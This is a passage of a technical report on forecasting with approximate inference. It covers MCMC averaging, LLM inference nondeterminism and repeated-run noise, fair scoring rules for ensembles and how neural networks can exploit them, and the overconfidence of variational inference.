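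Krüger and colleagues consider three scores. For a quantity, the log score uses the forecast's density at the value that occurred. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes the Brier score for the event "the value is at most x" and adds it up over every threshold x. The Dawid–Sebastiani score depends only on the forecast's mean and variance, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Assuming that the chain has settled into its long-run behaviour and explores the whole posterior, they find these conditions for consistency:

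| Method | CRPS | Log score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the distributions | Finite mean | Bounded range, continuous densities, and an exact density that is never zero within the range | Finite, positive variance |
| Use the values as they are | Finite mean | Not applicable, since there is no density | Finite, positive variance |
| Smooth the values | The same conditions as for the log score | The conditions above, plus technical ones on the smoothing and the chain | Generally not consistent |
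| Fit a bell curve | Consistent only if the exact forecast is a bell curve | Consistent only if the exact forecast is a bell curve | Finite, positive variance |

The log score is so demanding because it gives an enormous loss when the outcome falls in a region where the approximation put far too little density. Reporting a probability of 0 is dangerous for the same reason. A finite set of draws contains little information about rare values, and the conditions for smoothing are also hard to check in practice. Krüger and colleagues suspect that averaging the distributions works for the log score under weaker conditions than their proof requires.

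They then ran a simulation in which they knew the exact forecast, and repeated it 1,000 times with correlated draws. Averaging the distributions from 150 draws gave a lower median CRPS divergence than smoothing 20,000 simulated values. Under the log score, averaging needed only 50 draws to do better than smoothing 20,000 values. They also tested thinning, the common practice of keeping only every tenth draw to reduce correlation. For the same computing time, keeping all 40,000 draws was better than keeping 4,000.

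Real data gave similar results. For US growth in 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014, the study ran 16 chains that differed only in their random seeds. Averaging the distributions produced scores that varied least from chain to chain and tended to be the best.

Suppose the visited hypotheses give a yes-or-no event probabilities that average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of ten independent probabilities has a variance of 0.001, whereas the share of ten simulated outcomes in which the event occurs has a variance of 0.021. The average also can't be zero unless all ten hypotheses give the event zero probability. The bridge program could have avoided most of its trouble by averaging the closure probabilities under its ten samples instead of simulating one year from each, if its model has a formula for those probabilities.

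### Why a language model changes its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The program divides the logits by a setting called temperature, and a function called softmax turns the results into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the divided logit. The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits. A model that reasons before writing out a probability may make thousands of these draws, and a different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different final probability.

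At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that, in theory, the output should then be the same every time. In practice it often varies, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and rounding can make the answer depend on the order of operations. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.

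The order of such operations can depend on who else is using the model, because servers process requests from many users together in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that adds four numbers for each request. With one request, the chip may split the work between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor can take whole requests and add their numbers from left to right. The two methods may give totals that differ in their last digits.

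In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that repeated runs differ mainly because batch sizes change. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, but rounding differences disappear only if the arithmetic for one request doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

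In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They gave four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters the same questions 50 times, in batches with other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% by as much as 5 percentage points. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models and chips.

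Most of the stable probabilities were close to 0. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved the most. This follows from softmax, where a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 and 0.01δ when p is 0.01.

These movements matter little when someone reads the forecast directly from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A range of 5 percentage points over 50 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss.

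Written forecasts are more vulnerable to differences between runs because one changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But once a single token differed, most pairs soon had almost nothing in common. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of commercially hosted models that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores obtainable from repeated runs, under settings meant to make the output deterministic.

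### How far repeated forecasts spread

The more averaging improves a forecaster's Brier score, the noisier the forecaster is. The average of ten independent runs has a tenth of the variance of a single run, so averaging them should improve the score by nine tenths of the single-run variance, whatever the forecaster's bias.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which language models search the news before giving a probability. A single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.1182, and averaging ten forecasts lowered it to 0.1140. The difference implies a variance between runs of about 0.0047, or a standard deviation of about 0.07. The median of the ten scored about the same as the mean, at 0.1138.

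More recent figures show even more noise. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with news search on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. Averaging ten runs lowered its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.105. If the runs on a typical question average 0.3, a single run could easily report 0.2 or 0.4.

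Correcting a single run for this noise improves the score much less than averaging ten runs. The usual correction pulls the report toward the average probability for similar questions, by a fraction equal to the noise variance divided by the total variance of the reports. If the long-run average forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the right pull is about 11%, and it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0012. Yuan and colleagues tried a correction of this type, pulling each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions, and gained 0.0013. Averaging ten runs gained 0.0100.

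They also measured how often the forecasts contradicted each other, which helps to separate noise from bias. Averaging ten runs should remove 90% of any squared inconsistency that is pure noise and none that is systematic. The squared inconsistency fell by 76% for an event and its negation, so about 85% of it was noise. It fell by only 21% for sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so about three quarters of it was systematic and would remain even with more runs.

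Runs that find different news articles disagree partly because they have different information, but averaging treats all of their disagreement as noise. *AIA Forecaster* reports a test in which a supervising language model looked for disagreements among the ten forecasts, searched for evidence to settle them, and revised the mean when it was confident. The revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1125, slightly better than the plain mean. Without the extra searches, the supervisor scored 0.1168. When it had to pick one of the ten forecasts, and so kept all of that run's noise, it scored 0.1191, barely better than the 0.1199 of an unaided forecast in that test.

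### The cost of repeatable answers

An operator can make a model's arithmetic independent of the batch, but this slows the server. Programmers usually do it by fixing one order of additions for every batch size, which prevents the chip from using the fastest order for each size. Zhao and colleagues found that this can cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. In tests by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415 because one of them needed a repeatable answer.

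Some methods are faster than fixing the order of additions. *CoRun* keeps the fast calculations but always runs them on batches of the same size, filling empty places with dummy requests. In one measurement with 32 requests, a step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with a fixed order of additions, and 32.6 with *CoRun*. *LLM-42* generates text in the ordinary way, then checks it with a repeatable calculation and redoes any part that differs. It does this only for requests that need repeatable results.

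Some systems that are supposed to give repeatable results don't always do so. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations gave identical logits in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four gave different logits in some cases of every type tested. Qin and colleagues' own system, which they formally proved repeatable, passed all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

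Repeatability helps people audit a forecast or find a bug, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. If a model's answers to a question average 0.3 and the repeatable run happens to give 0.4, everyone who asks will get 0.4. Over many questions, the expected Brier loss is the same as for a fresh random run each time. The noise has become a fixed error on each question, which is harder to detect because asking again gives the same answer.

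A forecaster that wants a better score should therefore average more runs rather than make each run repeatable. A server that loses 74% of its speed to repeatability could have produced nearly four ordinary answers in the time it takes to produce one repeatable answer, and averaging three independent answers removes two thirds of the variance.

### Comparing forecasters on few questions

Propriety concerns expected scores, but a benchmark has a limited number of outcomes. Suppose every event has a probability of 0.3. One forecaster always reports 0.3, and another reports 0.2 or 0.4 at random. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by 0.01. But on a single question, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09, because it depends on the outcome. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has the better average score about 14% of the time. An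 evaluator would need about 660 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If the second forecaster's errors were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the evaluator would need more than 16,000.

In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) built pairs of true and faulty forecasts of several quantities at once and measured how often each of five common scores would expose the faulty one. More outcomes made detection easier, but fewer samples per forecast could make it harder, because sampling error causes the score differences to vary more. Under realistic conditions, the scores generally failed to detect some basic errors, even though they are proper.

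A small benchmark can leave it unclear which model forecasts best. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) scored language models on 104 football matches, and their average Brier scores ranged only from 0.506 to 0.546, with no statistically significant differences. These scores cover three possible outcomes (win, draw and loss), so they aren't comparable with those above. Averaging the models' forecasts improved on their average score by only 0.0047, because the forecasts were mostly similar.

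Noise between runs adds to the uncertainty. A small change in a reported probability changes its Brier loss by about twice the size of that change times the distance between the probability and the outcome. With the noise and accuracy that Yuan and colleagues found, running the same forecaster twice on the same 100 questions would typically give average scores about 0.01 apart. That difference is as large as the gap between the two forecasters in the example, so a developer could rerun a benchmark and publish the luckiest result. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several trained models on 965 questions, first with one forecast per question and then with the median of five. The main patterns were similar, but some models changed rank.

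*AIA Forecaster* argues that error bars based only on the choice of questions greatly understate how much a language model's performance varies. This is true if a run's errors tend to go in the same direction on many questions. If each question gets its own independent run, the noise between runs adds to the variation in scores across questions, so those error bars already include it.

Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by comparing two forecasters question by question, since a surprising outcome usually hurts both. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them. It improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs. To test whether the second model was better than averaging, they calculated the difference in Brier score on each question and resampled the questions 10,000 times. Even with 1,587 questions,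 the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

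## Does scoring a set of samples reward sampling from one's real belief?

A forecaster that has run its model many times can average the results into one probability, or it can report the individual outcomes together as an *ensemble*. Applying a proper score to the share of members in which the event occurs rewards the forecaster for sampling from a more confident distribution than the one it believes. A *fair score* removes that incentive if the members are independent draws. If the members can depend on one another, even a fair score can reward very bad forecasts.

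### Forecasting with an ensemble

Small errors in today's weather measurements grow into large errors in next week's forecast. Weather services therefore run a model many times, varying the starting conditions slightly and adding random changes to processes that the model represents only roughly. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 15 of 50 members predict rain on Saturday, the share predicting rain is 0.3. AI systems now produce ensembles too. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that produces 64 members per forecast by feeding random noise into a neural network.

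Unlike a single probability, each member is a complete scenario, so an engineer can put all 50 through a flood model and count how often the river overflows. That frequency estimates the forecaster's real probability of a flood only if the members are draws from its real belief.

### Why "no" beats an honest draw

Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* uses an ensemble with one member to show that honest sampling can score worse than always giving the likelier answer. An event has probability 1/4, and the forecast must be yes or no. A forecaster that always answers no has an expected Brier loss of 1/4. A forecaster that samples honestly answers yes a quarter of the time, so its probability of being wrong, and therefore its expected loss, is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

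The Brier score is still proper here. The forecaster would do best by reporting 1/4, but it can only report 0 or 1, and 0 is closer. Larger ensembles allow more values but keep some of the distortion. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability p, and each of m independent members shows it with probability s. The share then averages s and has a variance of s(1 − s)/m, so

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (s − p)² + s(1 − s)/m.

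Honest sampling, s = p, makes the middle term zero. But the last term is largest at s = 1/2 and shrinks toward either end, so a small move away from 1/2 reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. Setting the slope to zero gives the best sampling probability for two or more members:

best s = (mp − 1/2)/(m − 1), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range.

For p = 0.25, the formula gives 0 with two members, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight, matching the values Ferro reports. The best s differs from p by (p − 1/2)/(m − 1) unless it hits 0 or 1. The distortion therefore always exaggerates the forecaster's confidence, and it shrinks as the ensemble grows.

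The formula reaches zero when p = 1/(2m), so a forecaster scores best by leaving any event less likely than that out of the ensemble. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, gives the example of an event that occurs 1% of the time. With 50 members, ensembles that never forecast the event get the best average Brier score. With ten members, the threshold is 5%.

Never showing the event with a 1% risk lowers the expected loss only slightly, from 0.0101 under honest sampling to 0.0100. A human forecaster might ignore that difference, but a training algorithm with enough data can optimize for it. The engineer with the flood model would then see no floods in its samples.

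The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, so the best sampling probability at each threshold is further from 1/2 than the true probability, which makes the ensemble too narrow. If the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Ferro finds that the best standard deviation to sample from is 0.38 with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight.

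### The fair correction

Let z be the share of members that show the event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The fair Brier score is

(z − y)² − z(1 − z)/(m − 1).

When the members are independent draws, the subtracted term averages exactly s(1 − s)/m, which is the variance term that penalized honest sampling. The expected loss is then p(1 − p) + (s − p)², which is lowest at s = p for any ensemble of two or more members. With two members and p = 1/4, honest sampling now has an expected loss of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for always saying no.

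Oddly, this score gives an ensemble with only one wrong member a loss of zero, the same as a perfect ensemble. Ferro explains that this is necessary because, when an event is rare, it usually occurs in no member of an honest ensemble and occasionally in one. If that one member added to the loss when the event didn't happen, the forecaster could do better by never including the event in the ensemble.

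The fair score also estimates what the same system would score with infinitely many members. To estimate the score with M members instead, Ferro multiplies the subtracted term by 1 − m/M. An evaluator can use this adjustment to compare a 10-member system with a 50-member one as if they were the same size.

The correction often makes little difference. In Ferro's example of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, it lowered the scores by about 5% and usually did not change their ranking. Some evaluators still leave it out. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) cites Ferro's argument but does not adjust for differences in ensemble size.

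Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2015), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, argue for leaving out the correction when people will use only the probability derived from the ensemble. If everyone reads the share of 50 members that predict the event as the forecast, a share that is always 0 is slightly more accurate for a 1% event than one that varies between 0, 0.02 and 0.04. But then nobody should treat a single member as a possible future. A forecaster that can report a number as well as an ensemble doesn't face this choice, because it can sample honestly and correct the share separately.

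### What fair scores cannot do

A fair score rewards drawing members from the right distribution, provided they are drawn at random. Ferro points out that no score can make a forecaster draw at random. Given the forecaster's belief, every possible set of members has an expected score, so the forecaster can work out the best set and issue that. For example, if the forecaster gives the event a probability of 0.3 and issues ten members, drawing them at random gives an expected fair Brier loss of 0.21, while choosing exactly three members to show the event gives 0.187.

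Under the uncorrected CRPS, the best ten values to issue are every tenth percentile of the forecaster's belief, from the 5th to the 95th. These values describe the belief well, but none falls in the most extreme 5% on either side, where a flood planner most needs scenarios.

With only one sample, a fair score for a yes-or-no event cannot depend on the forecast. If s is the probability of sampling "yes", the expected loss is (1 − s) times the loss for "no" plus s times the loss for "yes", which is a straight line in s. A straight line is lowest at one end unless it is flat, and it is flat for every belief only if both answers get the same score whichever outcome occurs.

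Dependence between members can also make the corrected Brier score unfair. Ferro shows that multiplying the subtracted term by 1 + cm/(1 − c) makes the score fair again if every pair of members has the same known correlation c, whatever the value of s. With ten members and a correlation of 0.1, this slightly more than doubles the correction. The evaluator has to know c in advance, because estimating it from the ensemble being scored makes the score unfair.

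If the evaluator ignores the correlation between ensemble members, the expected loss includes a penalty of c × s(1 − s), which adding members doesn't reduce. With a correlation of 0.1, the sampling probability that minimizes expected loss is zero for any event with a probability below 5%.

No useful fair score exists for some kinds of dependence between ensemble members. In Ferro's example, two members each show the event with probability s and both show it with probability sᶜ, where c is now a fixed exponent above 1. The members are independent if c = 2. For any other value, every fair score ignores the ensemble. Forecasters rarely state how their members depend on one another, so he recommends choosing the score based on how people will use the ensemble.

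### The log score errs the other way

Evaluators often apply the log score to an ensemble by fitting a bell curve to its members. Siegert and colleagues found that this rewards too much spread, whereas the uncorrected CRPS rewards too little. When the truth is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas imply that an ensemble of m members gets the best expected log score if it is sampled with a standard deviation of √((m − 1)/(m − 3)), which is 1.41 for five members and 1.13 for ten.

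Five draws sometimes land close together by chance, which makes the fitted curve far too narrow and the loss very large if the outcome falls well outside it. Sampling from a wider distribution reduces this risk. An unfair score can therefore make an AI system overconfident or underconfident, depending on which score its developers chose.

Siegert and colleagues derived a corrected log score that is fair if the ensemble members come from a bell curve. They tested it on forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1981 to 2010, comparing ensembles of up to 51 runs of a physical climate model with ensembles of temperatures from other years in the record. An ensemble of 29 other summers scored better than ten runs of the climate model under the uncorrected score, but the climate model scored better at every ensemble size once the correction was applied.

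For other distributions, the corrected log score is only approximately fair, but the fair CRPS has no such restriction. It is the average distance between a member and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two different members. The uncorrected version includes each member's zero distance from itself in the second average, so it rewards spread too little.

### Neural networks that exploit a fair score

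Fair scores are attractive for training neural networks because large ensembles take a lot of memory and computing time. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) notes that a fair score allows training with as few as two members. But a network may learn to coordinate its members, and the fair CRPS is easy to exploit when the members aren't independent.

Suppose there are two members and the temperature turns out to be 15 degrees. If they forecast 14 and 16, their average distance from the outcome is 1 and half the distance between them is 1, so the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 if they forecast −985 and 1,015, because any two members on opposite sides of the outcome get a perfect score. Independent draws can't reliably get this score because they often fall on the same side, but a network with access to both members can push them apart.

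Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied this at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). He first took simulated forecasts that were already perfectly reliable and applied a simple correction, which rescales the ensemble's average and each member's distance from it. Every corrected member then depends on the same average, so the members are no longer independent. He calculated which correction gives the best expected score:

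| Members | Score optimized | Spread divided by error | Variance of members divided by variance of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Uncorrected CRPS | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Fair CRPS | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 10 | Uncorrected CRPS | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | Fair CRPS | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 100 | Uncorrected CRPS | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | Fair CRPS | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Both ratios should be 1, and the correction should have left the forecasts unchanged. With three members, the fair score damaged the forecasts more than the uncorrected score did, yet it showed a large improvement, from 0.564 to 0.446.

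Roberts then trained two kinds of neural network to correct real forecasts of weekly temperature up to six weeks ahead. The first, the ensemble transformer, adjusts each member using the other members. The second, which he calls a trajectory transformer, adjusts each member separately but uses all six weeks of its forecast together. He trained both on the fair CRPS with forecasts from 1959 to 2017, once with three members and once with nine.

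All four networks improved the fair CRPS on forecasts from 2021 to 2023. With nine members, the ensemble transformer scored slightly better than either trajectory transformer, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. With three members, it scored much better still, but its spread was 2.8 times its error, and both were about ten times as large as in the uncorrected forecasts.

He also applied the networks trained with nine members to forecasts with 100. The ensemble transformer now made forecasts of departures from normal temperature worse than the uncorrected ones, although its nine-member scores had suggested an improvement. The trajectory transformer performed about equally well with nine or 100 members, and its spread stayed close to its error. Most of its benefit came from removing systematic errors in average temperature. Keeping the members separate is therefore one solution,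 but it prevents the network from using the rest of the ensemble. Anyone who can't keep them separate needs to compare spread with error to detect the problem, because the score alone isn't enough.

Even without such coordination, the fair CRPS can fail to penalize a bad member during training. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, note that if all members but one equal the outcome, the last can take any value without changing the score. ECMWF's AI forecasting model trains on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% uncorrected CRPS, which slightly penalizes that member's distance from the others. For a bell curve and two independent members, the spread that scores best under this mixture is about 5% too small, compared with 62% under the uncorrected score.

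### Confidence by counting answers

Developers often estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question several times. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one, so if seven of ten answers name the same city, the model's confidence is 0.7. The ten answers are an ensemble, so the same distortion should appear if a developer trains the model on the Brier score of that share. With ten samples, a model that assigns an answer an 80% chance of being right would score best by giving it 83% of the time. If it assigns the answer a chance of 95% or more, it would score best by giving it every time. This is an inference from the formula, and none of the studies described here tests it directly.

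The usual way of training models to reason has a stronger effect because it scores answers one at a time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) points out that the expected reward is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option, as with Ferro's one-member ensemble. If a model believed one answer at 60% and another at 40%, and had fully learned to maximize this reward, it would always give the first answer and be wrong 40% of the time.

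Some researchers treat agreement among a model's samples as a goal in itself. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) holds that a model should converge on one answer even at high temperatures. That may make its answers more dependable, but if its samples always agree, they no longer show its uncertainty.

Agreement among samples carries some information about whether an answer is correct. In mathematical reasoning, *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that answers a model gives very often are mostly right and those it gives rarely are mostly wrong, while frequencies in between are a poor guide. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared agreement with verbalized confidence on 100 trivia questions.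 For two models, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher verbalized confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 96% and 94% of the time. When confidence was measured by agreement with three extra samples, the figures were 77% and 79%. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The study is small, but more samples would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

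Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran the closest test of the sampling incentive in *Sample What You Say*. They asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to draw from a given distribution. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model output heads with probability 68%. They then trained it in groups of 64 answers, rewarding each answer according to how far its target probability exceeded its frequency among the other 63. They left the answer itself out of the count because including it pushes the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. After training, the probability of heads was 4.1%.

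Their training method also subtracts the group's average reward, which brings back a little of the same distortion. For two outcomes, their equation for the expected update has the same distorted optimum as the Brier score with 63 members. In theory, the model should therefore never produce an outcome with a target probability below 1/126, or about 0.8%. The trained model's 4.1% was still well above the coin's 0.5%, so this distortion was not yet the main source of error.

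Arabi and colleagues also tried giving all the answers in a group the same score, based on how closely their frequencies matched the target. They proved that, for some targets, the best strategy under this score is never to produce outcomes with a target probability below one divided by the group size. Training with the shared score left the typical distance from the target at its starting value of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, while rewarding answers individually reduced it to 0.13. The shared score also gives a model little indication of which answers to change, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from the distorted incentive.

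The target in these experiments was a distribution written in the prompt, but Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained models on real outcomes, such as the memory a program uses or how well a molecule dissolves. They scored 12 sampled answers together with the uncorrected CRPS. Ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 42 points for a model trained on the squared error of each answer separately. Scoring the samples together clearly helped, but the spread that scores best with 12 samples is still about 15% too narrow for a bell curve, by the same calculation that gives Ferro's CRPS figures. Park and colleagues rescaled every model's spread before measuring how often its ranges contained the outcome, which would have hidden this kind of narrowing.

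## What happens when the approximation is biased rather than noisy?

An ensemble can be too narrow because its score rewarded narrowness. Variational inference usually gives forecasts that are too narrow even when the score doesn't reward narrowness, and extra computing time doesn't widen them. A proper score on real outcomes penalizes this bias. Training on such a score can make a forecaster's reported probabilities match observed frequencies, but they can still be wrong on individual questions.

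### From a family to a forecast

Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the member closest to the exact posterior. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) focuses on *factorized* families, which give each unknown its own independent distribution.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a member of the family, q, to the posterior. It is the average of ln(q/posterior) over hypotheses drawn from q.

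The program can't calculate this divergence, because the posterior contains the intractable total over all hypotheses. But the divergence splits into three terms:

divergence = average of ln q − average of ln(prior × likelihood) + ln(total).

The total is the same for every q, so the program can leave it out and minimize the other two terms. These two terms with their signs reversed are called the evidence lower bound. Minimizing them can therefore find a member of the family that is closer than its neighbours, but it doesn't show how close that member is.

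In the earlier example, two quantities have an exact posterior that is a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. If both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the exact posterior for the first quantity, once the second is known to be b, has an average of 0.9b and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

A standard algorithm updates one quantity's distribution at a time while holding the other fixed. Here each update produces a bell curve centred on 0.9 times the other quantity's current average. If the second quantity's average starts at 1, the first quantity's becomes 0.9, then the second's becomes 0.81, and after 45 updates both are below 0.01. Every update produces the same variance, 0.19.

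The program therefore reports the uncertainty that would remain if the other quantity were known. Its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to 0.85, while the exact interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Under the exact posterior, the program's interval contains the quantity only 61% of the time.

### Why the usual divergence gives too little spread

The exact posterior makes the pair (1, 1) about 13,000 times as likely as (1, −1), because the two quantities nearly always move together. A factorized bell curve q with equal spreads makes these pairs equally likely. If q is wide enough to cover (1, 1), it also puts a lot of probability near (1, −1), where the posterior has almost none. The usual divergence penalizes this heavily because it averages over draws from q. It penalizes q much less for missing places where the posterior has probability, since draws from q seldom land there.

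The divergence is 0.83 when both variances are 0.19 and 3.43 when both have the correct value of 1. Averaging over draws from the posterior instead swaps the two figures, so the correct variances give the lower divergence. But a program that could average over the exact posterior would have little need for an approximation.

Even the correct variances don't make a factorized approximation accurate on every question:

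| Event | Exact posterior | Usual divergence (variance 0.19) | Opposite direction (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first quantity is above 1 | 16% | 1% | 16% |
| Both quantities are above 1 | 12% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| The first exceeds the second by more than 1 | 1.3% | 5% | 24% |

The usual approximation is overconfident about each of two quantities and underconfident about the difference between them. Its distributions are therefore only roughly "too narrow", and widening all of them would make some answers worse.

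Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that this conflict is unavoidable. If the unknowns are correlated, a factorized approximation can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the variance of each quantity, the precision of each quantity, or the generalized variance. For a bell curve, a quantity's precision is 1 divided by the variance that remains once all the other quantities are known. The generalized variance measures how large a region the whole distribution covers. In the example, matching these measures requires variances of 1, 0.19 and 0.44 respectively.

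The choice of divergence determines which of these measures the approximation gets right, if any. Margossian and colleagues rank several divergences by the spread they produce when all the distributions are bell curves. Two of them compare the slopes of the log densities, and their formulas give variances of 0.105 and 1.81 for this example. In other cases, these two divergences can shrink a variance to zero or make it infinite.

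### A sincere report of a wrong number

A forecaster that reports 1% for the first event in the table is being honest, because its inference procedure returned 1%. The procedure will return 1% again on the next run, so averaging runs can't help. If the model is right, reporting 1% raises the expected Brier loss from 0.134 to 0.155 and the expected log loss from 0.44 to 0.73.

If the forecaster knows that its method understates spreads, its best attainable report is higher than 1%, but it may not know how much higher. The evidence lower bound doesn't reveal how much the method understates spreads, and in a large model, possibly nobody knows the correlations that cause the error. A record of outcomes would reveal the problem, since only about 61 of every 100 such intervals would contain the true value.

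People still use the method because it is fast and because the bias often does little harm. Blei and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as modelling a billion documents for a search engine. They cite several studies in which its predictions were not noticeably worse. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) shows that, in a class of models with hidden variables, the averages it produces are about as accurate as the best standard estimates when data are plentiful.

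The error can also be hard to see in predictions. Suppose the forecaster predicts a measurement of the first quantity, and the instrument adds noise with a variance of 9. The exact variance of the measurement is 10 and the approximate one is 9.19, so the forecast's standard deviation is only 4% too small. The bias matters most when uncertainty about the hypotheses makes up a large part of the total uncertainty.

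### A good objective does not guarantee a good score

The variational objective compares two distributions over hypotheses, while a scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened. Pinsker's inequality limits the error in any event's probability to √(divergence/2), so a very small divergence would keep yes-or-no forecasts close to the exact ones. In the example, the smallest divergence in the family is 0.83, so the limit is 0.64, which rules out very little.

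A small divergence doesn't limit how large the expected log loss can be. Suppose an approximation leaves out a possibility that has a 0.1% chance under the exact posterior and is otherwise perfect. Its divergence is only 0.001, but its expected log loss is infinite.

A good score doesn't guarantee a faithful approximation either. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to 100 data points whose noise varied from point to point, using a model that assumed constant noise. A simple variational approximation was almost identical to the exact posterior. Artificially widening the approximation moved it away from the exact posterior but improved its log score on 10,000 new points, because wider forecasts covered more of the data.

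The exact posterior put the slope of the line between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, so the two variables were clearly related. The approximation with the best log score gave a range from −0.29 to 1.99, which includes a slope of zero, meaning no relationship. Someone who used the log score to choose an inference method would therefore have failed to conclude that the variables were related.

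The same thing happened without artificial widening when Deshpande and colleagues tuned SWAG, an existing approximation method. The setting with the best log score gave the worst approximation of those they tried. Even with a correct model for the noise, some widened approximations scored better than the exact posterior when there were only ten data points, too few to bring the exact posterior close to the truth. The log score measures how far a forecast is from the process that generated the data, and the exact posterior's forecast may also be far from that process.

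### Training on the outcome score

If the goal is to predict outcomes, a developer can choose the approximation by its score on outcomes. In the example with two correlated quantities, suppose the developer has outcomes from many similar problems. The best variance for the factorized family is 1 for questions about the first quantity alone, but 0.1 for questions about the difference between the quantities. The developer can therefore get either kind of question right, but not both with the same factorized approximation.

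Jinlin Lai and Yuling Yao introduced a general version of this idea, called predictive variational inference, in 2024. *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2026) sets out the current version. Like the ordinary method, it searches a family of distributions over hypotheses. But it judges each distribution by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses and applying a proper score to the result. The developer can choose the log score, the Brier score, the CRPS or a score for intervals.

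With the log score, ordinary variational inference takes the logarithm of each observation's probability under each hypothesis and then averages, while the predictive version averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm.

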